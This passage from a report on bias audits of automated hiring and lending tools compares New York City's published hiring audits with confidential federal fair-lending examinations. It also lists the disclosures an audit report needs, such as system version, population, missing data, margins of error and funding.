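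One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal requirement can increase a firm's legal risk. The retreat therefore weakens the main reason to test, while this risk still discourages testing. The two fair-lending analysis firms that are suing over the rule say they have already lost work because of it, though they have an interest in saying so. Lenders may keep testing mortgages, which the Fair Housing Act still covers, and some may keep testing other loans in case a later administration restores the old policy.

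States have taken up part of the work. Massachusetts settled with a student lender over its use of colleges' default rates, and New York and New Jersey still treat unjustified disparities in lending as potentially unlawful. A settlement deals with one lender after the harm has happened, whereas a programme of examinations makes many lenders check their models beforehand. Black and colleagues did not interview state regulators, so their study cannot show whether state supervision has a similar effect.

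### Supervision and publication

| | New York City hiring law | Federal lending supervision before the retreat |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts the test | A yearly duty, if the employer decides that the law covers its tool | Examinations, with or without a complaint |
| What the test covers | Selection or scoring rates by race and sex | Inputs, outcomes and often alternative models |
| Source of race data | Applicants' own answers | Mostly estimates from names and addresses, except for mortgages |
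| After a bad result | No required action | Examiners can press for changes and start formal enforcement |
| Who can see the results | Anyone who finds the web page | The lender and its regulator |

Supervision affects what companies do more than publication does, because an examiner can ask for more data and reject a poor explanation. Publication lets outsiders notice errors. Gerchick and colleagues could report random scores and impossible ratios only because employers had posted them. Lenders' practices remained largely unknown for decades because examinations are confidential.

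A law could combine the two. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish all audits on one website. If the agency also had the underlying records and a duty to examine a random sample of employers each year, including those that say the law does not cover them, a missing audit would be much easier to interpret. The law would have to impose this duty, because an agency can abandon a voluntary programme as quickly as the CFPB did.

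### What an audit report should disclose

The New York audits show what information readers need to judge a result. Gerchick and colleagues recommend several of the items below, and the others address problems found in audits elsewhere.

- System version. The report should give the tool's name and version, the date of first use and the cut-off that the deployer applies. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a change between two audits comes from a new model, a new cut-off or different applicants.
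- Population. Readers need to know whose records the auditor used, from which period, and whether they include people who started an application but did not finish. If the records come from several employers, the report should state what share comes from the one that publishes it.
- Unit of analysis. The auditor should specify whether each ratio describes a job, an employer or all of a vendor's clients, and give separate results for every job with enough applicants.
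- Missing data. The report should include the selection rate of applicants whose race or sex is unknown, as well as their number, and the range of ratios that their answers could have produced.
- Uncertainty. Each ratio needs a margin of error, and a finding of no gap needs the smallest gap that the test could reliably have detected. The auditor should also disclose how many comparisons they made.
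- Access. An auditor who ran the model on original records can support stronger claims than one who received a table from the vendor. The report should describe what the auditor saw and who chose it.
- Funding. Readers should learn who paid, whether payment depended on the result, and whether the company could edit or withhold the report. The pymetrics auditors, for example, disclosed that the company had funded their work.
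- Untested claims. If a report declares that a tool "passed", it should name the test and list what the auditor did not examine, such as age, disability, job performance or the recruiter's final choice. In the example with 400 applicants, the auditor could report a ratio of 0.92 at the median and add that they had not checked who got an interview.
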